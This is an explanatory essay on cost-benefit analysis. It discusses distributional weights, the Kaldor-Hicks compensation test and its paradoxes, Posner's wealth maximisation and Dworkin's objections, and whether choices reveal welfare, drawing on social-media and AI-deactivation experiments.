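A distributional weight is a multiplier that makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poorer person. With logarithmic utility, the weight is median wealth divided by the person's wealth. If the median is $100,000, roughly the American figure Bar-Gill uses, Ruth's weight is 0.5 and Omar's is 5. The table also gives results for an elasticity of 1.3.

| | Ruth's barrier | Omar's clinic |
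|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Benefit | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Willingness to pay | $9,750 | $1,900 |
| Weight, elasticity 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Weighted amount | $4,880 | $9,520 |
| Weight, elasticity 1.3 | 0.41 | 8.1 |
| Weighted amount | $3,960 | $15,420 |

With an elasticity of 1, the clinic is ahead by almost two to one, which is close to the true ratio of the benefits. In this case, the weighted amounts are what a person with median wealth would pay for the same benefits. Bar-Gill suggests adjusting the figures in this way. Comparing people at the 70th and 30th percentiles, he uses the midpoint of their wealth as the standard and finds that officials would have to multiply the poorer person's amount by between 7.85 and 24.64, depending on the size of the benefit.

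HM Treasury has given British officials a formula of the same kind, though it uses income instead of wealth:

weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Officials first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2.46 and a group with twice the median gets 0.41, so a pound counts six times as much in the poorer group. Everyone in a group gets the same weight, including any rich people in a generally poor group.

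The Treasury takes its exponent of 1.3 from a review of international evidence. With that exponent, the formula would put the clinic ahead by almost four to one if Ruth's and Omar's figures were incomes. That exaggerates Omar's benefit if the logarithm is right. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance: discounting*, from February 2026, uses an elasticity of 1.0 rather than 1.3 to compare people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer. It is not obvious why the value of extra money should fall more slowly as income rises when the richer person lives later.

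These disagreements make any particular weight open to challenge, including the weight of 1 that everyone gets when the figures are left unweighted. That weight is correct only if an extra dollar does as much good for Ruth as for Omar.

### Leaving equality to taxes

Many economists agree that a dollar benefits the rich less than the poor, but still oppose giving more weight to what poor people would pay. They would choose whichever policies people would pay the most for in total, and use taxes and benefits to make incomes more equal.

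In the town's case, the council would build Ruth's barrier, and the government would take $5,000 from Ruth and give it to Omar. Both would be better off than if the council had built the clinic. The barrier is worth $9,750 to Ruth, so she would still gain after paying the $5,000. The extra $5,000 would bring Omar 0.22, more than twice what he would get from the clinic. Even if administration used up half the money, the remaining $2,500 would bring him about 0.12, which is still more than the clinic would.

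Weights can also lead officials to provide things to poor people who would rather have cash. With an elasticity of 1.3, the clinic counts as a benefit of $15,420, so it would pass a weighted test even if it cost people with median incomes $15,000. If Omar's utility is logarithmic, about $2,100 in cash would do him as much good as the clinic.

Taxing Ruth may give her less reason to earn, but redistributing through legal rules discourages work as much as an equally redistributive income tax, and it also makes the rules less efficient. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument in a 1994 article. If courts favour the poor, a person who becomes richer loses some of that favour, which discourages earning as a tax does. The same reasoning applies to a council that chooses clinics over barriers because the people near the clinics are poor.

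*Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* (Ng, 2016) uses a similar argument to defend a version of the judge Richard Posner's proposal that courts should maximise wealth. Ng thinks the ultimate aim should be welfare rather than wealth, but that judges and officials should treat "a dollar as a dollar" in specific issues and leave equality to a general policy of redistribution. He argues that this would make every income group better off, even allowing for the disincentive effects of redistribution. His conclusion is about groups, so some individuals could still lose. For example, Omar could miss out on the clinic and get less from the general policy than the clinic was worth to him.

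None of this shows that people who would pay more benefit more. Ng wants redistribution as well as efficiency, which would be hard to explain if a dollar brought everyone the same welfare. He leaves redistribution to the tax system, so the poor do well under his proposal only if the people in charge of taxes actually redistribute. If the council builds the barrier and nobody transfers any money, Ruth gets a quieter street and Omar gets nothing, yet the project would still pass a compensation test because she could have paid him.

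Zachary Liscow argued in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018) that choosing policies by willingness to pay tilts a whole range of decisions towards the rich, and that how much this matters depends on the political and economic context, including whether taxes make up the difference. That is a question of fact, and the answer may vary from country to country. Taxes may not make up the difference because a town council usually has no power over income tax, and the legislators who do may never hear about the clinic.

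In the United States, cost-benefit analysis can even get in the way of redistribution through taxes. *Reforming regulation* (Leiserson, 2026) explains that the analysis conventionally counts a transfer as having no net benefit, because one person's loss cancels another's gain. A rule that moves money from rich people to poor people therefore has no measured benefit, but its administrative costs still count against it. In 2024 the US Treasury announced actions against a tax avoidance strategy used by large partnerships, and expected the actions to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of them, its analysis found only one economic effect, a saving of $163 million in compliance costs for businesses, and left out the lost tax revenue. The two sums cover different sets of rules, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other.

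Tax regulations were exempt from White House review for most of the past forty years, but both Trump administrations revoked the exemption. Leiserson proposes restoring it and also exempting rules on programmes such as Social Security and food assistance. The argument for leaving equality to taxes seems to require exemptions like these. If officials ignore distribution when they judge a road because taxes will deal with it, and also ignore it when they judge a tax rule, they never deal with it. The problem is only partial, because Congress can still redistribute by passing laws, which don't have to go through this review.

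### Official practice

British officials may use weights but do not have to. HM Treasury asks them to analyse distributional effects in proportion to their size. A short description is enough if the effects are small, but if a policy aims to redistribute, officials should estimate how it would affect each group's welfare. They must show unweighted figures alongside any weighted ones. MHCLG, the British housing ministry, also allows weights in benefit-cost ratios, mainly for policies that do more for people on low incomes.

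Weights are harder to apply in transport. The Department for Transport's *Distribution Incidence Research* (2026), by the consultancy Systra and the Institute for Transport Studies at Leeds, finds the case for weights persuasive but questions whether the department has the information to use them well. Only a few British transport models separate travellers by income, and the available income data are too coarse for most models.

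A more basic difficulty is that travellers may not keep the benefits. If a faster train makes a poor suburb more convenient, rents there may rise until landlords have most of the gain. An official who weighted time savings by passengers' incomes would then count the landlords' profits as help for the poor. This is less of a problem for an unweighted analysis, which counts a pound the same whoever gets it. The researchers tried to estimate how much of the benefit passes from travellers to other people, but could not produce figures that officials could use.

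The department had been developing a shortcut that assigned weights by the type, purpose and length of a journey. The researchers objected that incomes probably vary more among people who make the same kind of journey than among people in the same income band. An average weight for short bus trips to work, for example, would hide much of the income variation that weights are meant to account for. They recommended weighting by income group instead, although this would require new models. They also noted that governments around the world rarely use weights, and never in transport.

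In the United States, weights were part of the main official guidance for little more than a year. That guidance is Circular A-4, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to agencies on how to analyse regulations. The November 2023 revision let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). It applied to proposed rules from March 2024. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Cordes, who had been one of OMB's eight peer reviewers for the 2023 draft, returned to the case for a revision in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

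In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration carried out the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. Someone who worked on it defends weights in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), arguing that they put everyone's welfare on "a level playing field".

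Blomquist's *Advice on Guidance*, another peer review of the draft, took the opposite view. Blomquist wanted agencies to base their main estimates on conventional market values and report the effects on particular groups separately, so that decision-makers could judge the importance of each for themselves. This is a reasonable worry about a single weighted total, since readers can't tell whether a policy passed because people would pay a lot for it or because the people it helps are poor. With a single unweighted total, they can't tell whether it passed because it would do a lot of good or because the people it helps are rich. The British rule that decision-makers must see the weighted and unweighted estimates side by side partly addresses both problems.

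## Does a larger total of payments make society better off?

Cleaning the shared well passed a cost-benefit test because the three households would together pay $290 for a job that costs $240. The $290 is the sum of what each household would give up for a clean well, and nobody would give up that much alone. Two of the three households end up worse off, so anyone who thinks a larger total is better for society has to explain why.

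Economists have an uncontroversial notion of a social improvement, called a Pareto improvement after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is a change from which someone gains and no one loses. If the third household paid $70 of its neighbours' bills, the total they would otherwise lose, cleaning the well would be a Pareto improvement. The neighbours would pay exactly what the work is worth to them, and the third household would still gain $50. Most policies leave some losers uncompensated, so a government that adopted only Pareto improvements would do very little.

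### A test without comparisons

Nineteenth-century utilitarians would have added up welfare itself. They thought an observer could in principle measure utility, like weight, and compare it between people. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that most twentieth-century economists gave this up because nobody had found an accepted way to measure utility. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of utility between people had no scientific basis. If he was right, an economist could say who would gain from a policy and who would lose, but not whether it was worth adopting.

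In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a compensation test, which counts a change as efficient if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He thought an economist could recommend repeal by showing that the rest of the community could make up the landowners' losses and still be better off. Whether anyone should actually pay the landowners was, he wrote, "a political question".

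If the third household keeps its $70, two households are worse off and one is better off. Economists had said they could not judge such a situation without comparing people's welfare, which the test seems to avoid because it uses only the amounts each person would give up or need to receive. Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, point out that the test would let the state take a car from a dealer and give it to a customer for nothing, if the customer could have paid the dealer's price. In their view, the payment is half of what makes a sale an improvement, so an economist can't drop it and still claim the improvement. Hicks did urge reformers to be more explicit about how a government might compensate the losers, for example by adjusting taxes.

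### A change and its reversal can both pass

The test also has a logical problem. In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change can pass the test and then undoing it can pass too. He used a diagram, but the example of a small farm illustrates the same result.

Marta and Leo can grow 10 sacks of potatoes and 5 of beans, or 5 sacks of potatoes and 10 of beans. For Marta, a sack of potatoes is always as good as two sacks of beans. For Leo, a sack of beans is as good as two sacks of potatoes. So in the table below, Marta scores 2 points for each sack of potatoes and 1 for each sack of beans, while Leo scores 1 for potatoes and 2 for beans. The scores only record how each of them ranks their own food, so Marta's scores can't be compared with Leo's. Under an old agreement, Leo gets most of a potato harvest and Marta gets most of a bean harvest.

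| | Marta's sacks | Marta's score | Leo's sacks | Leo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly potatoes | 2 potatoes | 4 | 8 potatoes, 5 beans | 18 |
| Mostly beans | 5 potatoes, 8 beans | 18 | 2 beans | 4 |
| Mostly beans, if Marta compensated Leo | 3 potatoes, 1 beans | 7 | 2 potatoes, 9 beans | 20 |
| Mostly potatoes, if Leo compensated Marta | 9 potatoes, 2 beans | 20 | 1 potatoes, 3 beans | 7 |

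Suppose they grow mostly potatoes and consider switching to beans. Marta would gain and Leo would lose, but she could give him two sacks of potatoes and seven of beans, and both would be better off than they are now, so the switch passes. They make the switch, but Marta doesn't give Leo the food. If they then consider switching back, Leo would gain and Marta would lose, but he could give her seven sacks of potatoes and two of beans, and both would be better off than they were growing mostly beans, so the switch back also passes.

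This happens because neither harvest is larger in every respect. The bean harvest can do more for both of them if Leo gets most of it, and the potato harvest can do more if Marta gets most of it. The agreement gives most of each harvest to the person who likes it less, so the other harvest always looks better.

Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. That removes the contradiction but leaves Marta and Leo's case undecided. In 1950, Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter rule, under which a new situation counts as better only if it could make everyone better off than in the old one, however the goods in the old one were divided. Neither harvest meets that standard.

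### Adding up the money

In practice, officials usually add up compensating variations, counting a loser's as negative, rather than work out which goods the gainers could hand over. Robin Boadway discovered in 1974 that this sum can give the wrong answer even when the compensation test does not.

Suppose the farm now grows ten sacks of each crop every year, and only the division between Marta and Leo can change. Under the first arrangement, Marta gets five sacks of potatoes and Leo gets everything else. Under the second, Leo gets five sacks of beans and Marta gets everything else. Under either arrangement, no trade could help one of them without hurting the other, so no compensation could make both better off from a move between the two. Yet the sum of compensating variations is positive for a move in either direction.

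After a move to the second arrangement, Marta has both crops, so prices settle at the rate at which she would swap them, say $2 for a sack of potatoes and $1 for a sack of beans. Her food is then worth $25. She could be as well off as before with $10, the price of her original five sacks of potatoes, so she would pay up to $15 for the move. Leo has $5 worth of beans. He would need $12.50 worth, or twelve and a half sacks, to be as well off as before, so he would need $7.50 in compensation. Subtracting his $7.50 from her $15 leaves a gain of $7.50. If they then move back, Leo has both crops and the prices reverse. He would pay up to $15 and Marta would need $7.50, so the total is again a gain of $7.50.

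They could go back and forth forever, gaining $7.50 on paper each time, with the same twenty sacks between them. The calculation treats prices as fixed, but Leo's compensation is supposed to buy twelve and a half sacks of beans, and the farm grows only ten.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, argue that the ethical judgements behind using this sum as a cost-benefit test are indefensible. They also conclude that the sum can be positive when no compensation could make everybody better off, so the test can give contradictory results even where Scitovsky's problem doesn't arise. If a government can make lump-sum transfers, which are payments that people can't change by behaving differently, a positive sum is necessary but not sufficient for a potential Pareto improvement. The test is free of contradictions only if all households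 have almost identical preferences, of a kind that leads rich and poor to spend an extra dollar in the same way, and no real economy meets this condition.

Adding up the amounts becomes less reliable the more a policy changes relative prices. If relative prices stay the same, the sum creates no contradiction, and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law describes unchanged relative prices as the standard assumption of cost-benefit studies. The assumption is reasonable for Ruth's noise barrier, which will hardly affect the price of goods such as bread. But Kaldor introduced his test with the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to change the price of bread, and the test is least reliable for policies of that kind.

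### The first owner can decide the result

Even if prices don't change, the result can depend on who owns something to begin with. Suppose a poor woman owns a dose of medicine and would not sell it for less than $100. A rich man offers $60. The medicine stays with her, and moving it to him would fail the compensation test. Now suppose that the rich man owns the medicine and asks $70 for it, while both people need it as much as before. The poor woman can offer only $20, so it stays with him, and moving it to her would also fail the test.

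The woman's two amounts differ so much because the medicine is a large part of what she owns. If she has it, she can refuse any offer, but to buy it she can bid only what she can spare. The Big Questions' *Efficiency* (2010), a post on an economics blog, points out that most of what people care about costs only a small part of their income, so the two amounts are usually close. If so, the problem mostly affects things that matter a great deal to somebody, such as medicine, a home or a legal right.

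The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the same difficulty in *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980). He imagines winning the annual lottery for the chance to buy Wimbledon tickets at £5. He would not sell the tickets for £50, but if he had lost, he would not have paid £20 for them. Dworkin suggests that a transfer should count as increasing wealth only if it does so both by what people would pay and by what they would demand to sell, and that otherwise there is no answer to whether wealth has increased. This rule gives no answer for the medicine, because the rich man would pay more for it ($60 to the poor woman's $20), but she would demand more to give it up ($100 to his $70).

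This is a serious difficulty for a court that has to decide who owns a right in the first place. Glick and Lozada imagine rich drivers and poor pedestrians who both want the right of way at a crossing. They suppose the drivers would buy the right if the pedestrians owned it, so under the test, a judge should give it to the drivers. The drivers end up with the right of way in either case, but if the judge gives it to them, the pedestrians never receive the money the drivers would have paid.

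### Wealth maximization as an ethical theory

Richard Posner knew that willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. He still argued that judges should maximise wealth, by which he meant the total value of everything in society, measured by what its owners would pay for it. Dworkin illustrates this with a confectioner whose noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door. If the confectioner would lose $10 by turning it off and the doctor would lose $9 by putting up with it, the court should let the machine run. If bargaining cost nothing, the confectioner would end up with the right anyway, because he would buy it from the doctor. Since bargaining does cost something, the court should give him the right from the start.

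In his textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*, Posner accepts a much harder case. A growth hormone is scarce and expensive. A poor family has a child who will be extremely short without it, and a rich family wants it for a child who will reach normal height anyway but could grow a few inches taller with it. The rich family would pay more, so in Posner's sense the hormone is worth more to them. He does not deny that the hormone would bring more happiness to the poor family.

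Accepting that a larger total of payments makes society better off makes sense only if wealth is a different goal from happiness, as Posner believed. Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, quotes his claim that wealth maximization "provides a firmer basis for ethical theory than utilitarianism does". Two of his reasons were that utility is hard to measure and that a utilitarian has to count the pleasure people get from cruelty. Under wealth maximization, a cruel person can spend only what he has and must pay his victims whatever they demand.

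That protects victims who have rights and can bargain over them. Hammond asks what it does for animals, or for young children whose parents are callous. It also does little for people who cannot earn a living. Posner admitted that, under his theory, they have no say in how society uses its resources unless someone with money cares about them. He wrote that this "grates on modern sensibilities", but that he could see no way to avoid it.

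### Derek's book

In Dworkin's best-known objection, Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment. Society's wealth rises by $1 because the book now belongs to someone who would pay $1 more for it. Making Amartya pay Derek would not increase the total further, since Derek would gain the same amount that Amartya lost.

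Dworkin denies that the extra dollar is a gain at all, even one outweighed by the injustice to Derek. Some readers may disagree because they assume that Amartya will enjoy the book more, so Dworkin adds details. Derek is poor, sick and miserable, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and content and will probably never read it. The transfer reduces happiness and increases wealth, and Dworkin thinks the increase matters no more than the book going to whichever of them comes first in the alphabet.

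A defender might reply that no legal system designed to maximise wealth would let tyrants seize books, but Dworkin calls this an evasion. A utilitarian who supports a rule against seizure can still admit that the rule sometimes prevents a gain in happiness. Someone who thinks wealth is valuable in itself should likewise admit that something good happens when the tyrant hands over the book. If nothing good happens, a rise in wealth is valuable only when it leads to something else of value.

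Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, argues that the unit of measurement determines which half of a sale appears to increase wealth. Suppose Amartya does pay Derek $2.50 for the book. Measured in dollars, moving the book increases total wealth and the payment only redistributes it. Measured in books, moving the book leaves the total unchanged, because a book is worth one book to either man. The payment increases the total, because $2.50 is worth one and a quarter books to Derek and only about five-sixths of a book to Amartya. Dollars are the more convenient unit, but that doesn't show that the half of the sale that raises the dollar total is good by itself.

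### Posner's answers

Even if wealth is not valuable in itself, it could be a useful target, because judges who aimed at it might do more for people's rights or happiness than judges who aimed at those directly. Dworkin accepts that more wealth sometimes leads to other good things, but says Posner needs the much stronger claim that judges do best by pursuing wealth alone, at least in some broad class of cases.

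Dworkin also argues that Posner cannot use wealth to explain why people have rights. Posner thought that the law should give people the right to their own labour because they would pay the most for it. Dworkin imagines a detective novelist, Agatha, who is the slave of Sir George. He makes her write almost all the time because her books sell well. If she were free, she would write less and garden more, or become an interior designer. No bank would lend her enough to buy her freedom unless she promised to go on working as hard as Sir George makes her. Since she can't outbid him, he keeps the right to her labour if he starts with it. Posner's theory therefore can't be used to decide who should have the right in the first place, because the result depends on who already has it.

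Posner replied to Dworkin in *The Value of Wealth* (1980) and returned to the example in *The Economics of Justice* the following year. In the book, he assumes that Agatha would produce more as a free woman than as a slave. She could then afford to buy her freedom, and she would keep it if she had it from the start, so she ends up free in either case. Making her free at the outset saves the cost of the transaction. Hammond objects, rightly it seems, that this frees only industrious slaves. If Agatha wants her freedom so that she can work less, she can't earn enough to buy it, and Posner's argument fails.

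Posner also thought that critics exaggerated the problem of changing prices. He said that even if drivers were made liable for accidents that were not their fault, prices would not change too much to compare society's wealth before and after. He may well be right about that case, though Hammond complains that Posner offers no figures. But the argument doesn't help with Agatha's case, because her labour is most of what she has.

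Posner later retreated to a pragmatic defence, as Ng notes. In a passage that Ellerman quotes, he says that if distributive justice properly belongs to another branch of government, one can use the compensation test "with a good conscience". This position is much more modest than the one Dworkin attacked, and it gives a court a reason not to redistribute money in every dispute between neighbours. It still depends on the assumption, which Posner acknowledges, that a bigger pie is a social value however it is divided. Dworkin's story about the book is an argument against that assumption. Someone who values a bigger pie only because a government can share it out can answer Dworkin, provided that the government does share it out.

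### Gains over many projects

A sum of payments can be informative even if it has no obvious moral standing. The $50 surplus from cleaning the well means that the bill can be divided so that no household is worse off. A mediator who knew what each household would pay could propose that division. Glick and Lozada reject the compensation test but do not object to this use of the figures, because the compensation is part of the proposal.

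There is also an argument for the test when nobody compensates the losers. Hicks suggested in 1941 that if a community consistently made the changes that passed, almost everybody would probably be better off eventually, because people who lost from one change would gain from others. Suppose each project gives a randomly chosen half of the population $150 and costs the other half $100. After a hundred projects, the average person is $2,500 ahead, and only about one person in fifty has lost money overall. Ellerman objects that a total for many projects misleads in the same way as a total for one. The objection holds if some people still lose overall, but not if everyone comes out ahead, because then nobody has to add one person's gains to another's losses.

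The argument works only if the winners and losers change from project to project. A person who gains from only three projects in ten will be about $2,500 worse off after a hundred of them. Willingness to pay makes this pattern likely for poor people, because it favours projects that benefit richer people. Liscow imagines a city where a neighbourhood park costs $1 million. Residents of a rich neighbourhood would pay $2 million for one and those of a poor neighbourhood would pay $500,000, so only the rich neighbourhood's park passes the test. If the city keeps using this test, the poor neighbourhoods will keep losing unless their residents become richer or the city compensates them.

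## Do people's choices show what is good for them?

The problems with Omar's clinic, Derek's book and the two parks arise from comparing one person's money with another's. The case for willingness to pay began with a single buyer, where no such comparison is needed, and with the claim that Smith's own figure of $75 is the best guide to how much good a television would do Smith. That claim depends on two inferences, from Smith's choices to Smith's preferences and from those preferences to what is good for Smith.

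### From choice to preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that did not refer to utility or anything else in the buyer's mind. It used only what people bought and at what prices. If a shopper takes a basket of apples when she could have afforded a basket of pears, she reveals a preference for the apples. Samuelson assumed that she is consistent, so she will not take the pears on another day when she can still afford the apples. If her purchases satisfy a slightly stronger version of this condition, an economist who observes enough of them can work out her ranking of baskets, and from that her willingness to pay.

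Observers can infer a person's preference from a choice only if they know what that person believed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this with Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo prefers death to life without her. An observer who knew that Juliet was alive, and assumed that Romeo knew it too, would conclude that he preferred death to life with her. Similarly, the man who would pay $200 for a useless arthritis tonic wants relief from pain and believes the tonic will provide it.

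The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that motives cause a similar problem even when beliefs are correct. In a story from his *Rational Fools* (1977), two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen thinks the complaint makes sense. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because his friend's pleasure pleased him, he lost nothing by his friend's choice. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of what Sen calls commitment, which means choosing an option you believe is worse for you than another you could have. Someone who only saw him take the small apple could not tell which motive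 he had, or whether he thought it was the better option for himself.

Sen had made a related point in a 1973 lecture, using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence if he confesses, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose they both keep quiet because they believe in loyalty. Someone who inferred their preferences from their behaviour might conclude that each cared more about the other's sentence than his own, which could be false of both.

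The same ambiguity affects payments. A woman who pays $4 extra for fair-trade coffee may like the taste, enjoy thinking of the growers' better wages, believe that buying the cheaper coffee is wrong, or want to impress a colleague. The $4 accurately records what she would give up in every case, but it measures a benefit to her only in some. An economist could narrow down the explanations by offering her a blind tasting or finding out what she buys when she is alone. Sen's objection is therefore strongest against inferences from a single choice. But anyone who collects this further evidence is studying her motives, which Samuelson had hoped to avoid.

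Some economists use "preference" to mean whatever leads a person to choose, including duty and politeness. Choices then reveal preferences by definition, but preferences become weaker evidence of welfare. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends has done what he preferred in this sense, but that doesn't show it was good for him.

### From preference to welfare

On one view, being better off consists in getting what one prefers. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known counterexample in 1984. A traveller meets a seriously ill stranger and strongly wants her to recover. They never meet again, and years later she recovers without the traveller ever hearing of it. He got what he wanted, but it is hard to see how this made his own life any better.

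Hausman, who developed his view partly with the economist Michael McPherson, makes a weaker claim. He holds that satisfying a preference does not in itself make anyone better off. But he thinks people's preferences are good evidence of what would benefit them if they are choosing with their own interests in mind, are well informed, and are good judges of what serves those interests.

Willingness to pay can be reliable evidence of benefit for some goods and unreliable for others. A man who buys the same bread every week has tasted it, pays for it himself and can easily switch, so what he would pay is probably excellent evidence of what the bread does for him. His choice of a pension at twenty-five is worse evidence, because he makes it once and discovers the result forty years later.

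### Wrong forecasts and missing facts

Sunstein describes a rich New Yorker, Wilson, who would pay $1,000,000 for a summer home in Aspen. She would miss her friends and her life in the city, and would eventually stop using the house, so she would be better off with the money. Even if Wilson knows everything about the house, she is wrong about how she will feel when she lives there.

There is evidence that ordinary buyers make smaller mistakes of this kind. Sunstein cites research showing that people's hunger while shopping strongly affects what they buy for the week ahead, although they won't be hungry for most of it. People who order warm clothes on very cold days are also more likely to return them. These returns are particularly good evidence because the buyers themselves reversed the decision. In another of his examples, museum visitors were offered a choice of a candy bar or the answers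 to a trivia quiz. Most chose the candy bar if they decided before taking the quiz, and the answers if they decided afterwards. This is weaker evidence because it shows that their preferences changed, but they may have been right both times.

People may turn down something that is good for them because they lack information about it. In Sunstein's example, Andrews is poor and refuses to pay $600 for a health insurance plan, although it would greatly improve her chronic back problem and do her far more good than the money. Perhaps she doesn't know that the plan covers her back. But Sunstein also uses her to illustrate short-sightedness, and suggests that she may have stopped hoping for anything better. Unlike Sunstein's readers, a real official wouldn't know that the plan was worth more to her than $600. The official would see only her refusal, which could equally mean that she needs the money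 for rent. Telling her what the plan covers would help only if she didn't already know, but it is an easy way to find out whether that was why she refused.

### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If poor people have adapted in this way, they may offer little for something that would do them a lot of good, and giving them more money would not immediately raise their offers.

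Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum think this happens to people who have been deprived for a long time. Sunstein reports Sen's finding that widows in India rated their health better than widowers did, although the widows were less healthy. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they did not consider their conditions unhealthy or feel angry about them. A survey at that time would presumably have found them willing to pay very little for clean water.

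Dismissing every adapted preference would be a mistake. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess is not wrong to value it. Elster distinguishes people who deliberately learn to want what they can have from people whose wants change without their noticing, but it is hard for an outsider to tell which has happened. The women's poverty would also have reduced what they could offer. One could provide the water and ask them a year later whether they would give it up. A refusal would be some evidence that their earlier offers were too low, but not proof, because people also adapt to having things.

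### A month without Facebook

Researchers can test for some of these mistakes by paying people to give something up and then asking how they feel. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they asked 2,743 American Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks. Participants gave their figure before they learned the offer, so exaggerating could not increase the payment and might make them miss an offer they would have accepted. The median was $100. The mean was $180 after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's American users.

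The researchers then took the 61% of participants who had asked for less than $102 and randomly chose some of them to receive $102 for staying off Facebook. More than 90% of this group complied. Leaving freed an hour a day for the average person, who spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. People who left knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy. They also reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. A change of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. About 80% said that leaving had been good for them.

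If these people had asked for too much because they didn't know what life without Facebook was like, a month without it should have corrected their mistake. When Allcott and colleagues asked again what participants would want to stay off Facebook for another four weeks, the experience had reduced the average figure by up to 14%. That suggests some misjudgement, but most of the original valuation remained.

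People may also have wanted Facebook for reasons that a questionnaire about mood would miss, such as following the news or organising a charity. Allcott and colleagues say it is not entirely clear whether the surveys or the payments are the better measure of welfare. They also found that participants had some idea of what was good for them, since those who had thought well of Facebook beforehand were less likely to be glad they had left. The experiment provides little evidence about the people who asked for the most money, because the part that measured well-being excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more.

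Later experiments have found similar or smaller effects. Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, report two large trials before the 2020 election, in which some users left for six weeks and others for only the first week. An index of emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram. The magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

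A product can also have effects that its users don't think about when they decide what it is worth. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Most used them mainly for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks ended up 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than those who stopped for one day, and some described asking friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly. A user who values the assistant for the time it saves could easily miss a small increase in loneliness, but the experiment does not show that this harm outweighs the benefit.

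### Products that people use but wish did not exist

In the Facebook experiment, each participant left while almost all of their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked whether people would value social media differently if everyone around them left as well. More than 1,000 American college students took part. The researchers asked about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks alone, about leaving when other students had also been offered money to leave, and about having all the participating students at their university leave together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages:

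| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need this much to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need this much to leave if others were also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay this much for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay this much for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

The first and third rows seem to contradict each other, but they compare using TikTok with different alternatives. Let u(1, all) be what a student gets from using TikTok when everyone else does, u(0, all) what she gets from being the only one without it, and u(0, none) what she gets when nobody has it. The averages for TikTok then mean:

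u(1, all) − u(0, all) = $55

u(0, none) − u(1, all) = $24

Adding the two equations shows that, for the average user, being left out is $79 worse than a campus without TikTok. She pays to avoid being left out, which is so bad because other people use TikTok. For Instagram, being left out is $53 worse.

In a draft of the article, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) explained that even people who are fully rational and have perfect self-control can use an app they wish did not exist. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Once enough students use the app, a student who wishes it did not exist is better off joining than staying out, even though she and many others would be better off if nobody used it. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on the app's existence. When the researchers asked these users why they stayed, the most common answer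 was fear of missing out.

These students are choosing correctly from the options they have, but an economist would be wrong to treat the $55 as what TikTok adds to a student's life. For *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users, who valued four platforms at between $78 a month for X and $101 for Facebook. They used such figures to calculate that each platform produces between $53 billion and $215 billion of consumer surplus a year in the United States. But they asked people about giving up a platform that everyone else would keep. If many users are in the students' position, these totals include large sums that people would pay only to avoid being left out.

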